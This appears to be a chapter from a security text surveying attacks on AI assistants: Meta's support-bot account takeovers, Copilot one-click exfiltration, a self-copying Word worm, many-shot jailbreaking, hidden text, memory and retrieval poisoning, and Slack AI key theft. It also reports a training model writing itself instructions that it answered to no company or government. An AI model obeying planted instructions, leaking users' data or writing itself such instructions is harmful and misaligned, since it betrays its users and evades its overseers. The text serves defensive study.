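In March 2026, Meta announced an AI assistant to help people on Facebook and Instagram "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Between 17 April and 31 May, attackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They started a password reset on an account and, according to Gizmodo, asked the assistant to link their own email address to that account. The assistant then sent the reset link to their address.

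Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people, citing the company's filing with the attorney general of Maine. The intruders could read direct messages and see contact details and dates of birth. SecurityWeek lists the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior leader of the US Space Force among those affected. Later reports agree that the method worked only where the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone. An early report had suggested that the attackers could get past this protection.

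The model and the software behind it both failed here. The model accepted a request that a careful support clerk might have questioned, and the software sent a reset link without checking that the person was entitled to one. Meta told Maine that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path had prevented the system from verifying that the email address matched the account.

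Meta has an interest in describing the incident as an ordinary bug. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to the affected users, does not mention AI. But the company is right that the missing check was the more serious failure, which becomes clear if we imagine fixing only one of the two.

If Meta had only trained the model to be more suspicious, the attackers could have reworded the request until some version worked. The model would also have had little reason for suspicion, because an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox might type the same sentence as a thief. Better role perception would not have helped either, since the request did come from the user and account recovery was the assistant's purpose.

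If Meta had added the check and changed nothing else, the software would not have sent the link even if the model had agreed to every request.

Willison thought the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, because Meta had connected a chatbot to a system that could skip the whole recovery process. The Decoder relays another description, "confused deputy", an older security term echoed in David C's "confusable deputy". The two descriptions are compatible. The attackers needed no clever wording because the chatbot's authority did not depend on who was asking.

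Meta had some checks outside the model. The Decoder, citing a site called The CyberSec Guru, reports that an automated identity check sometimes intervened, but attackers fooled it with AI-generated video made from the owner's public photographs. Moving a decision out of the model therefore helps only if the software tests something a stranger cannot easily fake.

Every repair Meta has described concerns the software. The company turned the tool off, cancelled unused reset links, required new passwords and fixed the bug. Whittaker adds that Meta removed the code path that let the chatbot reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots for the same weakness.

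### Prompts that arrive in a link

In all these cases the attacker typed the message. But a message can carry the user's role tag even if the user wrote none of it. Some chat products let people share prompts through links that include text for the message box, much as a link to a search engine can include a query. If the link only fills in the box, the user can still read the text and decide whether to send it.

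*CoSnitch* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that removed this last step. Varonis found that a specially built link made Copilot run the text as soon as the page loaded, so the victim only had to click once. Copilot then followed the stranger's prompt in the victim's logged-in session, with access to any mail, files and calendar the victim had connected, and continued even if the victim closed the tab.

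In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account. Varonis also got Copilot to send out mailbox data by prompting it to put the data in a web address and then open that address, which delivered the data to the researchers' server. Varonis reported another flaw through which a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's stored memory.

The researchers say they learned about the automatic setting from Copilot itself. They asked it why a prompt could not run without the user's action, and its explanation mentioned an undocumented setting, which they then found made prompts run automatically. Developers can't count on attackers not knowing how an application works if the application answers questions about itself.

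Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft catalogued it as CVE-2026-24301 and rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. The company says that it has fully mitigated the flaw on its own servers, that users need to do nothing, and that nobody is known to have exploited it. It credits a Varonis researcher and two other people, one of them a Microsoft employee.

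Microsoft confirms that the flaw was real and serious, but its advisory gives little detail, so the account of the data theft comes mainly from Varonis, which sells products to prevent such theft. Varonis also describes a danger to enterprises, but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), a government alert, lists only the consumer edition and personal Microsoft accounts as affected. The risk to a company would have come mainly from employees who connected work accounts to a personal assistant.

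In January, Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) had described another one-click attack on the same product, and Varonis counts CoSnitch as the third Copilot flaw it found that year. Exploiting any of the three took only a click on a link that looked legitimate.

Training a model to rank its sources offers little protection here, because the stranger's text arrives under the user's tag. Even a model that identifies roles perfectly will treat the text as the user's. Only the surrounding software can detect that it came from a link and not from the keyboard.

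Conventional web software has a similar problem called cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. Websites commonly guard against this by attaching an unpredictable value to requests from their own pages and rejecting requests without it. A chat product can require the user to press a key before it runs text from a link. That would stop automatic execution but still rely on the user to read the prompt before sending it.

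### When users manipulate their own assistants

In many applications, direct attacks hardly matter, because people who manipulate their own assistants harm nobody. Suppose the office assistant can open only files that the employee could open anyway, and can send mail only in her name. If she gets it to ignore its instructions and recite its system prompt, she gains some odd text, but she can't do any real damage that she couldn't have done without the assistant.

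The objection fails when the assistant can do things that its user can't. The people who typed to Meta's assistant were technically its users, but they harmed the owners of other accounts. Similarly, if the car dealer's chatbot had been able to issue contracts, the dealer would have lost a car to a user's joke. A jailbreak can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the application. If a model tells its user how to make a weapon, it can endanger other people even though the user was entitled to use the model.

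CoSnitch is a harder case for the objection, because Copilot used only permissions the victim had. It read the victim's mail in the victim's session, and the request looked like the victim's own. Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions protects other people from that user, but a stranger who can write the user's prompt can still reach everything the user can.

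## The context window as an input channel

A model computes each new token from everything in its context window, so a line in the caterer's email can affect the output even if the model doesn't treat it as the employee's message. Training influences how much effect the line has but doesn't exclude it from the computation.

One planted email can therefore interfere with several tasks. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes how Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions in emails sent from outside to an organization that used Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook. The instructions could make Copilot change calendar times in a daily summary and insert internal material into replies to the attacker. Måløy also used a fake tool result to make Copilot report that the organization was under cyberattack. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-55145.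 Its fix works only for customers who turned on the setting that flags external senders.

### Learning from examples

A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), GPT-3 was the first model to demonstrate it. Suppose the employee pastes in twenty old catering orders, each followed by the one-line summary her department uses, and then adds a new order. The model will usually summarize the new order in the same form, even though the prompt doesn't describe that form.

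Examples can also teach a model to do things its developer trained it not to do. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models one long message containing an invented conversation in which an assistant answered a series of harmful questions. Each invented question and answer is one example, or "shot". The message ended with a harmful question for the model to answer.

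This requires a large context window. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some held a million or more, enough for several long novels.

The attack did not work at all on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples, but it worked consistently with 256, on requests ranging from deception to violent and hateful content. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, about 70,000 tokens. In another test, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the malign answers to yes-or-no questions designed to reveal traits such as psychopathy. All five models are now several generations old.

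Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a simple formula, known as a power law:

−E[ log P(harmful response | n examples) ] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. A lower value on the left side means a more effective attack. C determines how hard the attack is at the start, α determines how quickly extra examples make it more effective, and K is the floor for the value on the left side.

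If K is zero and α is 0.5 (values chosen only for illustration), quadrupling the number of examples halves the value on the left. A response that had one chance in 10,000 would then have one in 100, and quadrupling the examples again would raise that to one in 10. An attack can therefore get steadily stronger while still failing nearly every time, and a developer who counts only successes would miss this.

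Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, follow the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the jailbreak relies on the same ability that lets a model learn the department's summary format. If so, removing the weakness might also remove an ability users want. The evidence is indirect, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. But the explanation fits their finding that larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before the jailbreak worked.

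Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. In the illustration, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. The researchers got a similar result when they trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten examples. They concede that such training might protect a product with a limited window, since the attacker would run out of room. But combining the examples with another jailbreak could lower C again.

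The researchers had more success with a cruder measure, adding warnings before and after the incoming text. This cut the success rate of an attack with 205 examples from 61% to 2% on requests involving deception. Putting examples of refusals in front of the text lowered it only to 54%. A written warning had made no difference to Riley Goodside's translation prompt in 2022, so the effect of warnings may depend heavily on the model and the attack. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness. Anthropic notes that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but would also make the model less useful to people who need it to read long documents.

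More recent evidence on length is limited. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the effect was not limited to models from 2023. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, studied agents, whose windows fill up with tool results as they work. Without any special protection, the agents scored 44.46% for usefulness on short tasks and 19.08% on long ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the accumulated text, which they think dilutes the model's attention. But long tasks also have more steps that can go wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a full window. Neither study shows whether hundreds of examples would still weaken the safety training of the leading models of late 2026.

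### Text that only the model sees

A model receives only what the software extracts from a document, which can differ from what a person sees on the screen. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to Copilot, so white eight-point text on a white page reaches the model as ordinary text. Willison notes that people already put white-on-white text in job applications, like the candidate in David C's example.

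Text can also be hidden in ways that don't involve colour. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that display nothing but can still become tokens if the application passes them on. Files carry metadata, such as document properties and image descriptions, which readers seldom open but software may extract. A model that accepts pictures can read words in them, including some that are too small or faint for a person to notice.

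How the application prepares the model's input determines which of these reach the model. An application that discards invisible characters and metadata blocks both. With Word, however, the preparation kept the hidden text and discarded the formatting, which was the only sign that anyone had hidden it.

A website can also show a model a page that human visitors never see. Willison describes a test from July 2026 in which Ayush Paul set up a site that checked which program was requesting the page and showed its planted text only to the one that fetches pages for Claude. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. A user who opened the page to check it would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had already identified the flaw, and it has since closed the loophole.

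Hiding text mainly keeps people from noticing an attack. It doesn't make the model more likely to obey, and people might also miss a visible instruction on page 80 of a report. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, makes the common suggestion that people review any document they attach before Copilot drafts or edits with it, but someone reading the page won't see white text. They would have to look for it deliberately, for instance by copying the document into a plain-text editor.

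### Input that outlasts its conversation

Text that enters an agent's context window usually stays there until the task ends, so the model rereads an email received at the first step before every later step. Wen and colleagues argue that each reading gives a planted instruction another chance to work. They tested undefended agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for studying prompt injection, and grouped the results by the number of steps in the run and the step at which the planted text first appeared.

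| Steps in the run | Attack success, text at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | | |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | |
| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Early text clearly succeeded more often, but repeated reading probably explains only part of this. In the four-step runs, text that arrived at the third step had one step left and succeeded 5.88% of the time. If each remaining step offered the same independent chance, text with three steps left would succeed about 17% of the time, far below the observed 60.53%. Early text may also work better because the agent has made less progress on its own task. A hijacked agent may also take extra steps to carry out the attacker's request, which would put successful attacks among the longer runs.

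There is better evidence that the text's presence in the window affects whether attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues had separate workers read the tool results and let only values in a fixed format reach the main agent. With this setup, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time.

Closing a conversation ends this kind of persistence, unless the assistant has a memory feature, which saves short notes about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations. The office assistant might save a note that the employee prefers brief replies, for example. But if it saves a line from the caterer, it may treat that line as the employee's own preference a month later.

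Ordinary companies have tried to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, meant to make an assistant remember the company favourably. The links were typically behind website buttons that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company.

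The senders were all real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. The most aggressive ones were written to store whole passages of marketing copy. The technique required hardly any skill, because website owners could get free software that produced such buttons. The software's makers promoted it as a way to be cited more often by AI.

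Microsoft counted attempts, though, and does not report how many assistants stored the message or changed their advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. The report's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The findings are good evidence that companies want to influence assistants' memories, but weak evidence that they have succeeded. Success would be hard to notice because a slanted recommendation looks like any other. Microsoft 365 Copilot users who think to check can view and delete its saved memories.

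The link method requires the user to click a particular button. iTnews reports that Måløy disclosed another method in June 2026, in which a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user only asked for a summary of the page. The memory persisted across web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft has fixed this for all its customers. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined persistence with data theft, which Microsoft has also patched. Varonis had also reported that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, so three reports describe the same kind of weakness in one family of products.

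Agents other than Copilot are also targets. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four ways that separate research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. In August, the security company Forcepoint published an analysis of how such an attack could unfold over weeks, which TechRadar summarizes in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. An agent reads hidden text on a web page and stores it as a fact, then later retrieves and trusts it in an unrelated task. The analysis does not measure how common such attacks are. The delay would make the cause hard to trace, since by then the page may have changed and the user may have forgotten visiting it.

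Planting a false fact may also be easier than planting an instruction. An assistant that treats the caterer's email only as data could still save the email's false claim that the company has a standing order for Thursdays, and plan next month's lunches around it.

### When the model writes its own context

A long job can fill an agent's context window before the agent has finished. The software then has the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary, which frees most of the window. Developers call this compaction. It discards a lot of text, which may include a planted instruction.

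If the instruction survives compaction, however, it may gain authority. A line from the caterer's email enters the window as a tool result, but after compaction it is part of a summary the model wrote. OpenAI's original ranking of sources placed a model's earlier output above tool results, so a model trained on that ranking might give the line more weight after compaction.

Research on stored reasoning suggests that this concern is realistic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a model's hidden reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks that can be sent back later. In a paper that Willison described in August 2026, researchers found that they could reuse a block in another session, for another user or with another model. They got one model to reason about sending data to an outside server, then gave the encrypted reasoning to another model. Models seemed much more likely to follow instructions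 that reached them in this form. Ye and colleagues had got a similar result with forged reasoning, but these blocks contained genuine reasoning from elsewhere. The attacks stopped working after the researchers notified the three companies.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a case in which a model added instructions to its own context, with no outsider involved. As Willison recounts it, the model was practising a routine programming task by reinforcement learning when it compacted its work into a summary. In the instructions it added there, it wrote that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to companies or governments. It went back to programming without mentioning the instructions, and a later summary left them out. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's behaviour in that run.

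*OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model from its Astra family, and that at least one of the invented instructions changed behaviour. OpenAI described the problem as extremely rare and said the final Astra model came from a different training run.

Willison calls these "self-generated prompt injections", but nobody planted the text, so they aren't evidence of how often outside attacks succeed. They show that a summary can carry instructions that neither the developer nor the user wrote. A filter that checked every incoming email and web page would have missed them, because they didn't come from outside.

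### Documents that copy their instructions

Unlike a poisoned memory, which affects one person's assistant, text in a shared document can also reach other people's assistants. Måløy found that Copilot for Word could carry hidden instructions from one document into the next.

He gives the example of an employee preparing a financial report. She downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts, unaware that attackers have compromised the site and that the file contains hidden instructions. When she uses the analysis as source material, Copilot alters the company's own figures in her report and copies the hidden instructions into it. She shares the report, a colleague uses it as a source for another report, and the same thing happens again. By then, the attack can spread without the website or the original file. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures.

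A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. Researchers had applied the idea to language models before Måløy did. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that sent planted text on to the user's contacts, and Måløy cites Morris II, an earlier demonstration of self-copying prompts in email assistants. He believes his is among the first public demonstrations in which such text spreads between documents through normal work in a mainstream office suite.

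The instructions are copied only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an affected document is in the window, as The Next Web points out, so they spread more slowly than the word "worm" may suggest. According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, Måløy did not show that merely opening or sharing a document sets off the instructions, and his report contains no evidence of attacks on real organizations. The attack also installs no malware. But the user doesn't always have to choose the affected file, because Copilot can find one while searching their OneDrive for relevant material.

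Copying also undermines Måløy's advice to treat documents from outside as untrusted when using Copilot. That advice could protect the employee who downloads the market analysis, but her colleague receives a report from inside the company, from someone he knows, about a subject she works on. The report did come from her, but he can't tell from that where the hidden text came from. Måløy also recommends checking anything Copilot has written or edited before reusing or sharing it, which is more useful to the colleague. He would still need to know the correct figures to notice that Copilot had halved them.

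Microsoft has tried twice to fix the problem. Måløy reported it on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. A new editing feature in Copilot, released on 3 April, stopped his original wording from working. On 9 April, he got the attack to work again by changing its task to manipulating financial figures. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced both the attack and the copying with the newer GPT-5.6.

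He published his account on 28 July, after Microsoft had received 144 days, including two extensions. The attack still worked with every current mitigation in place, and he knew of no robust fix for attacks of this type. He therefore withheld the wording but described the mechanism, arguing that organizations could not reduce a risk they had never heard of. His tests show that the attack could get past each fix, but they do not measure how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

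According to The Next Web, Microsoft relies on several layers of protection to block malicious instructions "at multiple points", and advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces. Måløy thinks the problem is more basic, because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document is already influencing the judgement. If a second model does the checking, an attacker can try to manipulate that one too.

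This is a good reason not to rely on a model's judgement alone, but it doesn't show that such a check always fails. An attacker would have to mislead both the checking model and the drafting model with the same text, which may be harder than misleading one of them. Some checks need no model, and ordinary software could detect white text on a white background before Word discards the formatting. That would stop this way of hiding instructions, though an attacker could still put them in black type in an appendix that nobody reads.

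## Retrieval as a dependency on outside sources

The employee in Måløy's example chose the market analysis herself. With retrieval, software chooses passages from a collection, so anyone who can add text to the collection can try to get that text chosen.

### How the software ranks passages

The software prepares the collection before anyone asks a question. It cuts each document into passages of perhaps a hundred words. An encoder, a small model built for this purpose, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Encoders learn to give texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. When the employee asks a question, the encoder turns that into a vector too, and the software scores the passages against it. A common score is cosine similarity:

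cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, though real vectors have hundreds of numbers. The k passages (often 5 or 10) with the highest scores go into the context window.

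Some systems skip the division and use only the top of the fraction, the dot product. A passage can then score higher only because its vector is longer. For example, (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3) but scores twice as high. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found these systems easier to attack, probably because an attacker has more room to raise the score.

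Neither score measures whether a passage is true, who wrote it or whether it is still in force. Suppose the employee asks how late she can cancel Thursday's lunch without paying, and k is 3. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank without the planted passage | Rank with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note that echoes the question and gives a false deadline | 0.91 | – | 1 |
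| Event plan with the date and room for Thursday's lunch | 0.82 | 1 | 2 |
| Minutes in which staff complain about last Thursday's lunch | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Caterer's contract, clause on ending the service | 0.76 | 3 | 4 (left out) |
| Caterer's price list | 0.58 | 4 (left out) | 5 (left out) |

The contract is the only passage with the right answer, but it is written in legal language and ranks only third. One planted note pushes it out of the top three. The other two passages are about the lunch but not about cancelling it, so the model reads nothing that contradicts the false deadline.

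### False information and planted instructions

The planted note contains no instruction, so it would mislead even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly, as would the caterer's email that misstates the cancellation terms. A planted passage can also carry an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction to forward the event plan.

Planted instructions can do more than false information, since they can be written to make an assistant use its tools for a purpose unrelated to the question. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) concentrates on false information because it is easier to plant. Publishing a false claim where a system will collect it takes little skill.

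*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted passage for the attacker's chosen question, and the passage must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because text that closely matches a question may contain no answer, and a convincing false article may rank too low for the model to see. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

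Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the question in advance and can add passages to the collection, but can't read the collection or query the model. In the version described here, the attacker also doesn't know which encoder the system uses. They suggest that the attacker might edit Wikipedia, put up a website or work for the company. They cite an estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

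Researchers planted five passages for each of 100 factual questions to make models give an answer chosen by the attacker. With a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions dataset, Google's PaLM 2 gave that answer 97% of the time. The rate was 99% with a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91% with one of 8.8 million. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer 88% to 97% of the time on the smallest collection. All these models are several generations old, and PaLM 2 is no longer available.

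The collection's size gave little protection because the system kept only the five top-ranked passages for each question, and the attacker had planted five for each. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so for most questions the model had no genuine passage to compare them with.

Both conditions mattered. Passages built only to match the question filled the context window but succeeded 3% of the time. False passages without the matching part succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, where the search often missed them, and 100% of the time on the 5.2-million-passage collection, where the search rarely missed them.

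Zou and colleagues also tried planting instructions instead of false information. The instructions had a lower success rate (62% against 97%), partly because the search returned them less often. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both attacks on GPT-4o-mini, instructions succeeded on 94% of questions and false information on 62%. Which attack works better seems to depend on the model.

### One planted passage among honest ones

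Zhang and colleagues also added correct passages to the collection. In the original Natural Questions data, a search usually returns only one passage with the right answer. They added more for each question in two steps, and the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% after the first step and to 3% after the second. The attacker's passages now had to compete for places in the search results, and the model had several correct passages that agreed with one another.

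Later attacks hold up better as the collection expands. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage per question. The passage gives the false answer and attacks the credibility of sources that give the right one. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, one of CorruptRAG's two variants succeeded on 88% of questions with the original collection, 50% after the first expansion and 20% after the second.

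The most informative test on a newer model is in *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026). Korn argues that letting an attacker fill the whole context window tests a model's obedience more than its judgement. Korn planted a single passage among 2.68 million and used 921 questions for which the search also returned a correct source. Four systems, all running GPT-5-mini, answered the questions. The standard system searched once and read ten passages. The second, an agent, could search any number of times. The third gave each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate. The fourth, a "recursive" system, wrote small programs to sift about 2,600 passages on the topic.

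Korn compared the CorruptRAG passage with an ordinary wrong passage, which was written in the style of an encyclopedia and did not try to discredit other sources. The last two columns cover questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted passage.

| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of the CorruptRAG passage | Success of an ordinary wrong passage |
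|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

Even with nine other passages available, the standard system usually based its answer on the planted one. It both gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases, so users would rarely have had any warning.

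The agent's advantage probably comes from searching again and finding sources that agree. The recursive system may have compared the evidence more carefully, or thousands of other passages may simply have outnumbered the planted one. Korn's design can't distinguish between these explanations. The attacker also didn't adapt the passage to any of the four systems, and someone who knew that an agent would search twice could plant something for the second search.

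Tests that compare newer models are smaller. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attacks on each of five models in a standard system. Seven succeeded against GPT-5.3 (46.7%), nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60%) and 14 against Llama 4 (93.3%). Llama 4 was clearly the easiest of the three to mislead, but a difference of two attacks is too small to rank the other two.

### A collection that anyone can join

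An assistant that searches the web retrieves from a collection that anyone can add to by publishing a page. Companies already compete to appear in its answers, a practice called generative engine optimization. Some of this involves only good writing. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) considers it unacceptable for pages to distort facts, invent evidence, hide commands for the model or conceal a commercial purpose.

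Martinez considers an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues (2025) the strongest published demonstration of manipulation across several commercial systems. With text the researchers placed on pages they controlled, an assistant recommended a fictitious camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0%. The products have since changed.

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports larger effects. The researchers added text to a product's description and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3 to rank products. For home and kitchen goods, the two most effective kinds of text put the chosen product first in 77% to 83.5% of cases. A third kind, a string of characters that looks like gibberish, did so in 30.5% to 34%. But Martinez points out that the models received a fixed list of ten products that already included the chosen one. The experiment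 therefore covers only Zou and colleagues' second condition.

On the open web, a page has to pass several stages before it affects anything:

P(page changes the answer) = P(assistant searches) × P(search returns the page) × P(page changes the answer once read)

In one audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose a search returns a manipulated page 10% of the time, and the page then changes the answer 80% of the time (both figures are invented). The page would change 0.422 × 0.10 × 0.80, or about 3.4%, of all answers, while an experiment that gives the page directly to the model would measure 80%.

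The stages can also conflict, as Zou and colleagues' two conditions do. Martinez describes a test on 171,003 documents in which rewriting pages to attract citations made the search less likely to return them, and final citations fell by about 6%. Across the survey, Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect on whether assistants find a page. The figures for recommendations are therefore good evidence that models are easy to sway, but they reveal little about how often this happens in practice.

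### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known attempt to fill this collection is Pravda, a network of Russian websites. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder puts one site's audience at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

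A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

Accounts differ on how the network's articles reach a chatbot. The Alliance for Securing Democracy says they enter the training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing an effort to infiltrate "the retrieved data". The remedy depends on the route, because a falsehood learned in training stays until the developer retrains the model, whereas a search engine can drop a site the same day.

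Later studies found much smaller effects. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a Harvard test, run from Manchester and Bern, that put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to four chatbots. It found that 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarize their larger study from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, and that when they do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to tests that used too few questions and models.

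Yet two reports from autumn 2026 found high rates. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 responses from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian.

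These findings can be reconciled because the studies asked different questions. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which it calls data voids. On such topics, a search has few accurate pages to return, much like the Natural Questions collection before Zhang and colleagues added correct passages to it. Greene and Shapiro included general questions about Ukraine, for which there is plenty of good reporting, and the chatbots did best on those. An attacker may therefore gain more by inventing a story that no newspaper has covered than by publishing millions of articles about a widely covered one.

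The Latvian study counts citations, but an answer can cite a state broadcaster and still be accurate, and most of the answers were accurate. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and the rest came mostly from state media and institutions that operate openly. The rate of hostile citations did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them more to how assistants select Russian-language sources than to any coordinated campaign.

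A study by the British think tank Demos falls between the extremes. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a third-hand report, about one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims by an outlet under EU sanctions, and 52% rebutted them. Together, the studies are good evidence that assistants sometimes repeat propaganda, especially where there are few other sources. They are much weaker evidence that sites written for chatbots caused it, because nobody has compared the answers with those the same assistants would give without those sites.

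### Private and public text in one index

Besides changing an answer, an attacker can use a planted passage to try to extract private documents, if the collection holds any.

An index that covers a whole company will contain documents that a particular employee is not allowed to read. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) states that a person's request should draw only on the records that policy allows that person to use, not on everything in the index. As with the salary file, the software has to enforce this before the passages reach the model.

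Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages, followed this rule but was still vulnerable to an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in August 2024. Willison describes its search as retrieval over public and private data that the user has access to. In the attack, an employee keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel that only she can see. The attacker has an account in the same Slack workspace and posts an instruction in a new public channel with no other members. When the employee asks Slack AI for her key, the search returns both messages because she is allowed to read both. The model follows the attacker's instruction and gives her a link disguised as a step to log in again. The link's address contains her key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker.

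The user would have had trouble tracing the answer to the attacker's message. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* notes that the answer cited only her private channel and that the message did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". The reply correctly described who could read the attacker's message, but the danger was what the message could make the model do once it was in the same context window as the key. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required an existing account in the workspace and worked only under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had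 no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

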